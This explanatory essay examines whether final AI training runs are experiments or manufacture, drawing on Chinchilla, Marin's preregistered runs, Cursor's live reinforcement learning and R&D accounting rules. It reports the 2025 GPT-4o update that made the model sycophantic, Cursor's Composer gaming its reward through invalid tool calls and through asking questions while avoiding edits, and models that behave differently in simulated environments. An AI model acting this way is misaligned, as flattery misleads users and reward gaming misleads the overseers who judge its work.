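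Chinchilla is about as close as a large run has come to meeting the standard. Hoffmann and colleagues asked whether a smaller model trained on more text would beat Gopher, their comparison model, with the same amount of computing. The result was uncertain because the 2020 rule implied the opposite. Chinchilla beat Gopher on a large range of tests, including by more than 7 percentage points on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects.

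But the comparison was not fully controlled. Chinchilla also used a different optimizer (the procedure that adjusts the weights to reduce errors), kept a more precise copy of its weights during training, and drew on the same sources of text in slightly different proportions. When Hoffmann and colleagues compared the old and new training set-ups on a model of 680 million weights, the new one was clearly better, so some of Chinchilla's lead may have come from the set-up rather than from the model's size or the amount of text. The small trial with 2.8 and 4.7 billion weights was better controlled, but it is weaker evidence about large models. Chinchilla's documentation also lists research on language models as the main intended use, so the large run closest to an experiment was not made chiefly for customers.

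A run for a commercial model seldom has even that much control. The nearest comparison is the company's previous model, and the new one may differ from it in data, size, architecture and post-training all at once. A forecast can partly make up for this, because a single run can test a definite prediction. If a developer expects a loss of 1.94 and gets 2.10, it knows that something went wrong, but it has to run smaller trials to find out what.

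### Where the research compute goes

The phrase also gives a misleading idea of how developers spend their money. Research compute is the computing that a company uses for experiments, data generation and training, rather than for serving customers. Denain and Wu, writing for Epoch AI in March 2026, estimated that final training runs accounted for 9.6 per cent of spending on research compute at OpenAI in 2024, 22.6 per cent at MiniMax and 12.3 per cent at Z.ai, the latter two both Chinese companies.

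The OpenAI figure comes from an earlier Epoch AI estimate that about $500 million of $5 billion went to the final runs. MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed their spending when they went public in January 2026, and it came to $141 million and $216 million over the twelve-month periods that Denain and Wu used. Denain and Wu estimated the cost of each released model's final run by working out how many chip-hours its calculations would take at realistic speeds and multiplying by a rental price of $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. They matched each year of spending with the models released in the year starting one quarter later, because companies spend the money some months before a release.

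These estimates have wide margins of error. One MiniMax video model, Hailuo 02, could have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. Leaving out the whole Hailuo family lowers MiniMax's share to 12.2 per cent, but that figure is too low because the total still includes whatever MiniMax spent on research for Hailuo. Z.ai's disclosure covers computing services bought from others and leaves out research on its own hardware. Chips also sit idle more often during research than during a final run, so final runs probably accounted for a larger share of the calculations than of the spending.

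Only a very large error would make any of the three shares a majority. The remaining 77 to 90 per cent is not all experiments, since it includes spending on artificial training text and unreleased models, which Denain and Wu could not separate out. Even so, "the training run is the experiment" does not describe most of the spending.

Denain and Wu also looked for signs that companies need less exploration when they can copy others. A company behind the frontier can learn from publications, rumours and the leading models, and should then be able to put more of its research compute into final runs. MiniMax's higher share fits this idea but Z.ai's does not, and three companies are too few to settle the question. The idea assumes that much of what developers learn comes from the work before the final run and is useful to other companies.

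### What the loss leaves out

It is reasonable to call a training run an experiment, because a developer may not know whether a model does what customers want until it has trained the model. Scaling laws mostly predict the loss, whereas customers want a model that writes correct code or answers questions honestly.

The loss is an average over huge amounts of text, so rare behaviour hardly affects it. Suppose some behaviour involves one token in 100,000, and a new model gives those tokens about 150 times the probability that the old one did. The average loss changes by only 0.00005. A forecast of the loss could be right to three decimal places without revealing the change in behaviour.

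Performance on particular tasks is harder to forecast than the loss, but it can sometimes be done. Before GPT-4 finished training, OpenAI registered predictions of its scores on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, using models trained with at most a thousandth of the computing. It left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. Most of the predictions were good, but GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest group. More recently, *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, 2026) reports predicting benchmark accuracy for training budgets up to 6.7 times larger than those of the small runs on which the predictions were based. That is much less than the thousandfold and ten-thousandfold gaps claimed for predictions of the loss.

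Averages can also hide failures on single subjects. Chinchilla easily beat Gopher on MMLU as a whole but scored lower in four of the 57 subjects, including college mathematics, where it got 32 per cent against Gopher's 37. GPT-4, by contrast, did very well on a task where a low score was expected. The task, Hindsight Neglect, tests whether a model can judge if a bet was sensible without being swayed by how it turned out. Larger models had been doing worse at it than smaller ones, so an extrapolation would have put GPT-4 lower still.

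The K2 Team had a surprise of this kind in 2026, when they tested their finished merged model and found that it struggled with unfamiliar agent software. The fault could have come from the specialist training or the merging, and may have had nothing to do with the size of the pre-training run.

Sometimes the training itself goes differently at a larger size. Marin, an open project begun at Stanford University, trains models in public. In 2025 it trained a model with 32 billion weights, using nearly the same data and schedule that had worked for its 8-billion-weight model. Marin reports that most of this worked at the larger size too, but the loss became unstable in a way that neither the smaller model nor short trials of a 70-billion-weight model had led the team to expect. Around step 80,000 the team switched to an architecture with a component that keeps certain numbers inside the network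 from growing too large, and the instability stopped.

These cases show that the results of large runs can be uncertain, but they don't supply a question or a control. A developer that finds an odd trait in a new model has made an observation, possibly an important one, but can't tell from the model alone whether the trait came from the data, the model's size, a stage of post-training or chance. To find out, the developer has to change one thing and compare the results.

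A developer can often make a controlled comparison without repeating the whole training run. It can return to a checkpoint and train two versions from there, or give one model two sets of instructions that differ in a single respect. These are proper experiments and can be cheap, but the large run only supplies the model being studied, as breeding supplies the mice for a biologist's experiment.

Developers in a hurry may skip even a comparison that takes little compute. When Marin discovered the benchmark questions, it also found a fault in how it had shuffled the data. It repeated the last part of training with both a new shuffling method and cleaner mathematics data. This was a sensible way to make a good model but a poor experiment, because either correction could have caused any change in the results.

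### Registering a run in advance

Marin is more careful about its smaller runs, and about some large ones. *Stanford's Marin foundation model* (Kilaru and Hall, 2025) describes a project that shares both a model and the whole scientific process behind it. Marin records every experiment as an issue, a public page on the software site GitHub, where anyone can see the mistakes as well as the successes. Marin's *Selected Experiment Reports* lists experiments with links to their issues and logs, and often a conclusion. In one experiment, the team tried many settings for a common optimizer and was surprised to find that nearly the same settings worked best in three different situations.

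Some of these models are trained only to answer a research question. Marin's *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens* has 6.7 billion weights and was trained on about 7 billion tokens. That is roughly one token per weight, about a twentieth of what the Chinchilla rule recommends. The model would make a bad product, but researchers need to train some models that are far from the best balance of model size and training text in order to find it.

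It belongs to a family called Delphi, which Marin trained with one fixed recipe to forecast larger runs. According to Marin's *About Delphi*, the team forecast the final loss from runs with 300 times less computing, registered the forecast in advance, and came within 0.2 per cent. The team also repeated the runs it had set aside to check the forecast, using different random starting points. Repeats show how much the loss varies by chance, which a developer cannot measure from a single large run.

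Researchers in medicine and psychology adopted the practice of registering forecasts to stop people from choosing their question after seeing the answer. Publishing a forecast before a training run likewise stops a developer from later claiming to have expected whatever result it got. *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* (Liang, 2026) describes a model with 129 billion weights, 16 billion of them active at a time. The team forecast a loss of 2.252 before launching the run, and the actual loss was lower. That is good news for anyone who wants to use the model, but the forecast still missed, if perhaps only slightly, and people can see the miss because the number was public.

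Marin's record is limited evidence about frontier developers. Its 129-billion-weight run used about a sixth of the computing that DeepMind had used for Gopher years before, and Marin does not have to hide its methods from competitors. Even though Marin works openly, it managed some of its large runs to get a good model, as a commercial developer would, rather than as experiments. Marin says of its 8-billion-weight model that the phases of training "were not planned in advance". The team began to finish the run, found that it had more time, raised the learning rate again and changed the data, and later added datasets that had only just become available. Google's *Training Marin 32B* (2025) reports that on most days a single person kept the 32-billion-weight run going.

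Liang writes of the registered run that "we want to know it'll be good before we even start training". If the forecast were perfect, the run would test only the forecast, and after enough successes even that test would become a formality. Forecasts of a model's behaviour are nowhere near perfect, but forecasts of its loss seem much closer, at least when a developer keeps to a recipe it has already tried at several sizes.

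A final training run can be an experiment on whether the patterns from small models hold at full size, but only if someone wrote down a forecast before the result was known. If two developers trained identical models and only one had published a forecast, only that developer's run would have tested one. Even a carefully prepared final run is a poor experiment on why the model turned out as it did, because there is no second model to compare it with. The developer chose most of the settings by comparing earlier models that were never meant for customers.

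## In what sense a training run makes the product

A final training run may be a poor experiment, but it gives the developer something to sell. People call at least three things the product. One is the file of weights. Another is the service that a company builds around the weights, with a chat window, memory, filters and a system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation). The third is the individual answer.

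Companies supply a model's weights, a service that runs it, and its answers. Cursor, which makes a code editor, built its own coding models by further training Kimi K2.5, whose weights the Chinese developer Moonshot AI had released openly, according to The Indian Express' *Cursor launches Composer 2.5 model for long-running AI coding tasks* (2026). ChatGPT subscribers pay for the service. Programmers who connect their own software to Grok 4.6, a model from SpaceXAI, the AI division of Elon Musk's SpaceX, pay for answers. Prices start at $2 per million tokens sent and $6 per million received, according to Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.6*.

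A training run makes only the model's weights, so whether it makes the product depends on how much of what customers want comes from them.

### The case that the model is the product

Alexander Doria of Pleias, a company that trains language models, thinks nearly all of the product comes from the weights. In *The Model is the Product* (2025), he argues that developers now train into the model abilities that software used to add from outside. Programmers used to build a research assistant by writing software that called a language model for a series of steps in a fixed order, perhaps to turn a question into search terms, choose among the pages found, and write a summary. For its Deep Research tool, OpenAI instead used reinforcement learning on browsing tasks to train the model to decide what to search for and which pages to open.

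Deep Research needs a browser to click and scroll, so Doria's claim that it works without any external calls can't be quite right. But the browser is a simple tool, and the difficult decisions have moved into the weights, which Doria calls displacing complexity. If training has already covered a wide range of situations, the software around the model can be short, and most of the value goes to whoever did the training. Companies that built their businesses on other people's models would face a choice between "training or being trained on".

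Some of Doria's commercial reasoning now looks wrong. He thought that developers could no longer make money by selling tokens, because chips could already produce far more than anyone wanted. A year later, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (2026), described inference volumes growing 10- to 100-fold. Doria also quoted a Databricks executive who predicted that the developers of closed models would stop selling direct access to them within two or three years. That period has not ended, but SpaceXAI was still selling Grok 4.6 by the token in August 2026.

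Cursor's history fits Doria's argument better. When he wrote, the main model Cursor had trained itself was a small one for completing code. By May 2026 it had released Composer 2.5, and in August Cursor (2026) announced that SpaceX had bought it, which gave Cursor access to far more computing for training. But SpaceX already owned a model developer when it agreed to pay $60 billion for Cursor, and Cursor's best models at the time were built on Moonshot's weights, so SpaceX presumably also wanted the editor, its users, the record of what they did, and the staff.

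Rickard's *The Model is Not The Product* makes the general objection by analogy with Google. Search quality is the core of Google's product, but Google also depends on its advertising network, infrastructure, free services and reputation. One of Doria's examples also supports the objection. He reports that the model Claude 3.7 Sonnet worked perfectly in Claude Code, a coding program from its developer Anthropic, while Cursor struggled with it and some heavy users cancelled their subscriptions. Both programs used the same model, so the difference in quality came from something other than the weights, though Doria takes it as a sign that capable models don't fit into older software.

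### Where the factory went

If the weights are the product, though, the final training run makes one item, and everything after that is copying. At two bytes per weight, the largest K2-Horizon model takes up 750 gigabytes, which a one-gigabit-per-second connection can transfer in under two hours. Every copy is identical, whereas Western Electric had to make each transistor separately and had trouble making them alike.

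The work that grows with the number of customers is inference. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six arithmetic operations per active weight for each token, and that inference takes about two. If $N$ is the number of active weights, $D$ the number of training tokens and $T$ the number of tokens the model later handles for customers, then

$$\frac{\text{computing for inference}}{\text{computing for training}} \approx \frac{2NT}{6ND} = \frac{T}{3D}.$$

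The K2 Team pre-trained its largest model on 15.1 trillion tokens, so inference would use more computing than pre-training after about 45 trillion tokens. This estimate is crude because it leaves out all the research before the run and ignores that chips work less efficiently when they generate an answer one token at a time. But Jackson and colleagues mention trillions of tokens of use at Cursor alone, so a popular model can plausibly need more computing to serve than it took to train.

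Inference is therefore the best counterpart of Western Electric's factory. Each unit has a cost, capacity can run out, and a company that doubles its sales must roughly double the work. But a factory can store identical goods in a warehouse, while a model computes each answer to order, so an answer is more like a telephone call than a telephone. Either way, training belongs with development, because it produces a fixed design that other machines then use repeatedly. On this view, research and development have merged, while manufacture remains separate.

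When a model's weights are open, the manufacturer can be another company, as it was for Bell Labs. Moonshot developed Kimi K2.5, and anyone with enough chips can run it. Another company can also use the finished model as raw material, as Cursor did when it built Composer 2 on a Kimi base. Lee Robinson of Cursor told critics that about a quarter of the computing used for Composer 2 had gone into that base and the rest into Cursor's own training.

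### When customers' use trains the next model

The separation holds only as long as serving customers leaves the weights alone. Some companies now train on live use, in a loop that runs roughly as follows:

1. The company serves a checkpoint and records how people respond to it, for example by rating an answer, keeping the code or complaining.
2. A program converts each response into a reward, which is a number.
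3. Training adjusts the weights to make highly rewarded behaviour more likely, which produces a new checkpoint.
4. The company tests the new checkpoint on stored tasks, and often on a small share of users while the others keep the old one. Software companies call this comparison an A/B test.
5. If the results are good, everyone gets the new checkpoint and the recording starts again.

Companies could avoid this trouble by training only on simulated tasks, and mostly they do. But Jackson and colleagues point out that a computer is much easier to simulate than the person using it. Models also sometimes detect the simulation. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano, who led research on Composer 2, says that a model may behave differently in an artificial environment and try tricks to get a better reward.

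In this loop, each answer is both a product a customer has paid for and training data. Bell Labs tested preproduction models in the field, but ordinary telephone calls did not change the telephone's design. If they had, nobody could have drawn a clear line between Western Electric's manufacturing and the engineers' design work. How far the loop removes that line depends on how fast it runs and how much people decide along the way.

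### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI went through a slow version of the loop in April 2025. On 24 and 25 April it released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, that made the model sycophantic. GPT-4o flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI published a fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), on 2 May.

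OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year. For each, staff typically tested many small changes separately, then combined them in a new round of post-training. The reinforcement learning used several reward signals, such as whether an answer was correct, safe or popular with users, and OpenAI gave each signal a weight. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also included changes to the use of memory and newer data, and each change had looked beneficial on its own.

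Changes that are harmless separately can do harm together. Suppose the main reward signal scores a candid answer 1 point higher than a flattering one, and three changes each add 0.4 to the flattering answer's score. The candid answer still scores higher with any one or two of the changes, but with all three the flattering answer is ahead by 0.2. These numbers are invented, since OpenAI did not publish its reward weights, but they match its early assessment that the changes together weakened the signal that had kept sycophancy in check. Users' ratings probably increased the sycophancy, because people sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them.

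Results on the stored tests were generally good, and the small group of users who tried the update in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but they were more worried about tone and style and did not explicitly report sycophancy. None of the launch tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems, such as users' emotional reliance on the model, but their work was not yet part of the launch process. Managers gave the test results more weight than the expert testers' impressions and launched the update, a decision OpenAI later called wrong.

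The A/B test was a weaker check than it seemed, because OpenAI judges such tests partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it had just trained the model to score well on them. A good score confirmed that the training had worked as designed, without giving independent evidence that the design was sensible. OpenAI's informal "vibe checks" were the part of the process that came closest to detecting the problem. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models, took OpenAI's reliance on them as more proof that the whole industry runs on vibes, and he had a point about the lack of rigour.

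By Sunday 27 April OpenAI could see that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, which removed much of the harm within hours and left the model's weights unchanged. A full repair meant replacing the weights, so on Monday OpenAI began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about a day.

OpenAI then promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality as reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence was a tester's judgment and the A/B tests looked good. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy, give interactive testing more weight, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before launch. It said it would announce even small updates and list their known limitations, but it did not promise to stop training on users' ratings.

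This loop connected serving to training only loosely. Months could pass between updates, people decided what to combine and whether to release the result, and OpenAI still had the previous checkpoint when it needed it. Users' ratings influenced the next version much as customer complaints influence next year's car, except that a program turned the ratings directly into changes in the weights.

### Cursor's production training

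Cursor runs the loop in hours. Its Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit, and the programmer presses the tab key to accept. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, reports over 400 million requests a day and works through a simplified version of the reward. Suppose Cursor wants Tab to show a suggestion only if the chance of acceptance, $p$, is at least 25 per cent. It can give 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. The average reward for showing a suggestion is then

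$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25,$$

which is positive only when $p$ is above 0.25. Training on this reward teaches the model when to keep quiet, without anyone having to build a separate filter. Cursor's real reward also takes account of the size of the suggestion, among other things.

To improve the average reward $J$, Cursor needs to know in which direction to move the weights, $\theta$. A standard result called the policy gradient theorem gives the direction:

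$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\nabla_\theta \log \pi(a \mid s, \theta)\, R(s,a)\right].$$

$s$ is the state of the programmer's code, $a$ is what the model does, $\pi$ is the probability that the model does it, and $R$ is the reward. For each suggestion, the formula multiplies the change in the weights that would make that suggestion more likely by the reward, then averages the results over many suggestions. Updating the weights this way makes accepted suggestions more likely and rejected ones less likely.

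The average has to be over suggestions from the current model. Once Cursor has adjusted the weights, the old suggestions come from a model it has replaced, so it must put the new checkpoint in front of users to get fresh ones. In 2025 this took 1.5 to 2 hours per step. Each release at Cursor therefore supplies the data for the next training step, and a company that stopped serving customers would have to stop this kind of training too.

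The method also needs a lot of customers. In a common form of reinforcement learning, as the newsletter SemiAnalysis explains, the model attempts the same task several times, and training reinforces the attempts that beat the group's average. But a programmer normally sees only one suggestion, so there is no group to compare it with. Jackson and colleagues say that the signal is noisy and that progress takes large batches of data, so a research group without a popular product could hardly copy the method.

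The new Tab model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions than the old one, and users accepted them at a 28 per cent higher rate. If the second figure is a relative rise, users accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), and nearly all the gain came from leaving out suggestions they would have rejected. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* (2025), part of the documentation for a reinforcement-learning toolkit, calls this the first successful use of such training to improve a production service.

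By March 2026 Cursor had extended the method to Composer, a model that carries out whole programming tasks. In each cycle, Cursor collects billions of tokens of user interactions, turns them into rewards, adjusts all the model's weights and tests whether the model has got worse. A cycle takes about five hours, so users may get several versions in a day. In A/B tests of the improved Composer 1.5, the model's edits stayed in users' code 2.28 per cent more often, users sent 3.13 per cent fewer dissatisfied replies, and delays fell by 10.3 per cent. The first two gains are small, and Cursor published no margins of error.

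Composer also found ways to collect reward without doing better work. Cursor had been discarding any example in which the model made an invalid tool call, such as a faulty request to read a file or run a command. These calls carried no penalty, so Composer learned to make them on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting them as bad results. In another case, part of the reward depended on the model's edits, so a risky edit could lower the score but a question to the user could not. Composer began asking more questions and editing less. Cursor had deliberately scored Tab higher for making no suggestion than for making a bad one, but a coding agent has to write code to be useful. Staff noticed the falling edit rate and changed the reward.

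Jackson and colleagues think live training is easier to correct than simulated training because real users complain when a model cheats, which makes each attempt a kind of bug report. They argue that if the reward captures what users want, a higher reward means a better model. GPT-4o gives good reason to doubt that users will always object, since users in OpenAI's A/B test liked the update, including part of what was wrong with it. Cursor is in a better position because code either works or doesn't, and programmers delete bad code. But Composer usually gets its feedback within an hour, so an edit with a security flaw that nobody finds for months counts as a success.

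The loop can also spoil the tests that are supposed to control it, which happens easily when the same company writes the product, collects the data and sets the tests. Cursor checks new checkpoints on CursorBench, a private set of tasks taken mostly from its own code. In *Recursive Model Improvement*, a talk to engineers, Robinson (2026) said that Cursor keeps this code out of training. But Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5* reports that an older copy of the code accidentally got into that model's training data, giving the model an advantage of unknown size. Cursor left the benchmark out of its published results.

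Even at Cursor, the loop covers only the later part of training. The model has to be pre-trained first, which Moonshot did for Composer 2 and 2.5. Robinson's list of what uses Cursor's computing still has separate entries for serving, training, making tasks and rewards, evaluation, and research, though all of them need the same kind of chips. He counts A/B tests and checkpoints for Cursor's own staff as serving, along with answers to customers.

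### Larger models and slower loops

In July 2026 Cursor and SpaceXAI released Grok 4.5, which they had trained together. The training data included trillions of tokens from Cursor, recording how programmers and AI agents worked with code and software tools. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that SpaceXAI was selling the model more for coding and agent work than as a consumer chatbot, so the data came from the kind of customer the company wanted to win. The link between use and training was looser than in Cursor's five-hour loop, because the records came from people using earlier models and Grok 4.5 was trained on them before its release.

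Older models also helped to make newer ones. For Grok 4.5, Cursor's engineers specified problems and ways to check the answers, and large groups of AI agents built the practice environments, some of which would have taken hundreds of engineers months. Cursor describes this as one way it used its previous model, Composer 2.5, to speed up work on the new one. Grok 4.5 then produced new training examples for Grok 4.6, which came out about five weeks after it. A company can thus sell a model to customers while using it to make the next one.

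SpaceXAI may have run a faster loop earlier in the year. The news site Aigazine described a weekly cycle for the trial version of Grok 4.20, in which the company released an update, collected feedback, improved the model and checked the result with A/B tests. This is weak evidence that serving the model fed back into training it, because a weekly update could have changed only the system prompt and not the weights.

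### Whether a release is a study

Developers sometimes call a release a "research preview". OpenAI released ChatGPT as a free research preview in November 2022 and said it wanted to learn about the system's strengths and weaknesses. In February 2025 it also called GPT-4.5 a research preview and offered it first to people paying $200 a month. The label is a warning to users that a model may be unreliable or may not last. It gives little information about what the company is studying, and the company can still charge for the model.

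An A/B test is a better candidate for a study because it meets all three of the previous section's requirements for an experiment. OpenAI used one to test whether users would like the GPT-4o update, and probably got the right answer, but it needed to ask a different question.

A release to everybody has no control group except the same users a week earlier, but it reaches far more people than a trial. If a fault affects one user in 10,000, a trial with 1,000 people has only about a 10 per cent chance of including an affected user ($1 - 0.9999^{1000} \approx 0.095$), while 500 million weekly users would include about 50,000. So a developer can learn things from a full release that it could not have learned from any reasonable trial. But sycophancy was not a rare fault, so with ten times as many people in the A/B test, OpenAI would have measured their approval more precisely and still made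 the same mistake.

OpenAI did not plan the April release as a study. It expected the update to be subtle and did not announce it in advance, so users did not know they were trying a new personality. OpenAI learned from the release by watching for problems afterwards. The promised trials with volunteers would be closer to ordinary research, because people would know they were taking part. Outside testing can also continue after a launch, as it did with Grok 4.6, in which case customers are already relying on the model while testers look for faults.

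Cursor's loop is harder to classify. It compares the results of different behaviour thousands of times a day, more systematically than most studies do, but the findings go into the weights, where nobody can read them. After a week, Tab may be better at predicting when programmers want a suggestion, even though Cursor's staff know no more about programmers than before. Live training can therefore improve a product without anyone doing research in the usual sense, although it also gives researchers plenty to investigate. Cursor's staff learned something general when they worked out why training had encouraged the broken tool calls.

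The following table compares how far the stages have merged, with serving in the place of manufacture.

| Company and model | Research and development | Development and serving | What remains separate |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-4o (2025) | Merged in post-training, where staff tried new reward signals on the model they sold | Partly merged: users' ratings shaped updates that came every few months | Review before launch, and the decision to release |
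| Cursor, Tab (2025) | Merged | Merged: each release supplied data for the next training step, in 1.5 to 2 hours | The choice of reward |
| Cursor, Composer (2026) | Merged in post-training | Merged: a new checkpoint as often as every five hours | Pre-training of the base model for Composer 2 and 2.5, at Moonshot |
| SpaceXAI and Cursor, Grok 4.5 and 4.6 (2026) | Merged: Composer 2.5 helped in making Grok 4.5, which produced training examples for Grok 4.6 | Partly merged: records of earlier use went into the training of Grok 4.5 | Named releases, about five weeks apart |
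| Moonshot, Kimi K2.5, as used by Cursor (2026) | Not disclosed by Cursor's account | Separate: Cursor trained the weights further and served the result | Serving, at another company |

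## How accounts and official statistics classify training

A company doesn't have to decide whether a training run is research, development or manufacture, but its accountants have to record the cost under some category, and national statisticians want a yearly figure for its research and development. Statisticians mainly consider whether the work seeks new knowledge, while accountants consider whether the spending leaves the company with something that will earn money later. A final training run can do both, so the two professions may treat it quite differently.

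### Five tests for research and development

The OECD's *Frascati Manual* first sets five criteria that work must meet to count as R&D, then divides R&D into the three types described at the start.

1. It is novel. In a business, that means aiming at findings that are new to the company and not already in use in its industry, so copying a competitor doesn't count.
2. It is creative, in that it rests on original ideas and goes beyond routine changes.
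3. It is uncertain. At the outset, nobody can be sure of the result, or of the time and money it will take.
4. It is systematic. People plan it, give it a budget and keep records.
5. It is transferable or reproducible, so that other researchers could use or repeat the results. A company may keep the results secret as long as its own staff could do this.

Statisticians apply these tests to whole projects, not single computations. The 7,000 tiny models trained for *LinMix* count as one project, which passes easily because the researchers had a new method, did not know which blend of data would work best, and recorded their findings.

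The final run is harder to classify because the company already intends to sell the result. The manual defines a prototype as an original model with all the technical features of the new product. It counts building and testing a prototype as R&D, but not making further copies for customers. The final run fits this description well because it produces the original weights. Its outcome is also uncertain enough to qualify, since a forecast of the loss leaves much of the model's behaviour unknown. Some runs may not be systematic enough, however. Marin did not plan the training phases of its 8-billion-weight model in advance, though it kept unusually good records.

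A routine update probably does not count as R&D. A developer that repeats last month's post-training with newer data does nothing novel or creative, even if the model improves. OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025 has a better claim, because it added a new reward signal whose effect turned out to be very uncertain. At Cursor, designing the five-hour training loop was R&D, and so was working out why Composer made broken tool calls. Once the loop is established, running another cycle is closer to routine operation. Changes to the weights also probably do not count as transferable knowledge.

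The manual adds that creativity requires a human researcher. In 2015 this requirement excluded automatic processes. It is harder to apply when AI agents build the practice environments for the next model, as they did for Grok 4.5. People still specified the problems in that case, which presumably is enough to meet the requirement.

Since the 2008 edition of the System of National Accounts, the international rulebook for measuring economies, statisticians have counted R&D as investment. The 2025 edition treats AI systems as a kind of computer software, which also counts as investment. A final training run therefore adds to a country's stock of assets whether it is classified as R&D or software, and statisticians mainly worry about counting it twice. Company accountants are much more reluctant to treat it as an asset.

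### When the cost of training becomes an asset

Accountants can either expense a cost or capitalise it. Expensing it means subtracting all of it from profit in the period when the company incurs it. Capitalising it means recording it as an asset and then amortising it, or subtracting it from profit gradually over the asset's useful life.

Companies in most countries outside the United States follow international standards. The one for assets without physical form, IAS 38, divides an internal project into a research phase and a development phase. A company must expense all research. It must capitalise development from the moment it can demonstrate six things:

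1. completing the asset is technically feasible;
2. the company intends to complete it and use or sell it;
3. the company is able to use or sell it;
4. the asset will probably bring in money, for instance because a market exists;
5. the company has the technical, financial and other resources to finish;
6. the company can reliably measure what it spends on the asset during development.

Small trials count as research, because the standard's examples of research include searching for alternatives and choosing among them. For a final run at a company with paying customers and plenty of chips, most of the six conditions are easy to meet, but technical feasibility is doubtful. A company that doesn't know whether its model will beat the last one can hardly show that it is about to complete something saleable. A company that has forecast the model's final loss to within a fraction of a per cent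 has a stronger case for treating the run as an asset, though the run is then less of an experiment.

IAS 38 also requires a company that cannot distinguish the research phase of a project from the development phase to treat all the spending as research. A developer whose phases have merged therefore has no asset to record. It could argue that the phases are distinguishable because it logs the chip-hours of its final run separately. Even then, it could not add the earlier trials to the asset, because the standard forbids companies to capitalise costs that they have already expensed.

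US rules, by contrast, generally require companies to expense both research and development costs as they incur them, on the grounds that the benefits are too uncertain. The US definition of development excludes routine alterations to existing products, much as the *Frascati Manual* does.

Software has its own accounting rules, and which one applies depends partly on how customers get the software. A company that sells or licenses software capitalises the costs it incurs between technological feasibility and the point when the software is ready for release. It can establish feasibility with a detailed program design or a working model. An AI developer has a working model only after training, when it has already spent nearly all the money and has little left to capitalise.

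If customers only send requests to software on the company's own servers, the rules for internal-use software generally apply. These used to divide a project into three stages. Companies expensed the preliminary stage, in which they compared alternatives, then capitalised most of the coding and testing, and expensed maintenance afterwards. In September 2025 the Financial Accounting Standards Board, which writes the US rules, dropped the stages in its *Accounting Standards Update 2025-06* because programmers no longer worked in that order. They built and tested software in pieces and revised the requirements as they went, which made it hard for accountants to decide which stage a project was in.

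Under the amended rules, a company starts to capitalise costs once its managers have authorised and funded the project and it will probably complete the software and use it as intended. It has to wait if significant uncertainty remains about the development, either because coding and testing have not yet resolved doubts about novel or unproven features, or because the company is still substantially revising what the software must do. The amendment takes effect for financial years beginning after 15 December 2027, though companies may adopt it earlier.

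These accounting rules were not written with neural networks in mind. In ordinary software, a programmer can resolve the uncertainty about a new feature by building a small version, then spend most of the budget on the rest. With a frontier model, much of the uncertainty lasts until the expensive training run is over. An accountant could reasonably conclude that the run does not meet the test for capitalising costs while much of the spending is still to come. Another could treat earlier small trials as the testing that resolves the uncertainty, at least for a new version of a familiar model.

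### One programme, booked both ways

Suppose a developer spends $900 million on trials and $100 million on a final run, all in one year. It releases the model on the first day of the next year and replaces it twelve months later. In that time, the model brings in $1,200 million after the cost of serving it. All figures below are in millions of dollars.

| | Everything expensed | Final run capitalised |
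|---|---:|---:|
| Year 1: trials | −900 | −900 |
| Year 1: final run | −100 | 0 |
| Year 1: result | −1,000 | −900 |
| Asset at the end of year 1 | 0 | 100 |
| Year 2: income after serving | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| Year 2: amortisation of the model | 0 | −100 |
| Year 2: result | 1,200 | 1,100 |
| Both years together | 200 | 200 |

The company pays the same cash and earns the same total profit whether or not it capitalises part of the development cost. Capitalising only moves a tenth of that cost from the first year to the year when the model brings in revenue. The other nine-tenths stay in the first year, so the balance sheet would list the model at $100 million even though it cost $1 billion to develop.

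The effect is also small for a company that develops a new model every year. If the developer doubles its spending to $2,000 million in the second year, it charges $2,000 million under the first method and $1,900 million under the second, which is 5 per cent less. The $1,900 million consists of $1,800 million for trials and $100 million of amortisation on the previous model.

The asset would also have a short life. Models released within the previous six months brought in more than 80 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Anthropic IPO puts mission-first capitalism to the test* (Grandhi, 2026). That would make it hard to justify amortising a model over several years. With a useful life of six months, the $100 million asset in the table would be fully written off by the middle of year 2.

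### What the companies report

MiniMax and Z.ai, the two Chinese companies whose disclosures Denain and Wu used, are listed in Hong Kong and report under international standards, so they would have to capitalise a final run that met the six conditions. Both recorded the computing bills in question as research and development expenses rather than as an asset, though they may have capitalised other costs. This is some evidence that the more permissive rules make little difference in practice, but it comes from two young, loss-making companies, where technical and commercial doubts are easiest to justify.

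The most detailed accounts from a larger developer are Anthropic's. On 26 October 2026 the company made public its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which companies file with the US Securities and Exchange Commission before selling shares to the public. The cover gives Anthropic's industry code as 7372, the Commission's code for prepackaged software, and *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 17 November, keeps it. The code officially classifies Anthropic as a software publisher rather than a research organisation, but it describes only the company's main business and does not affect how the company books each activity.

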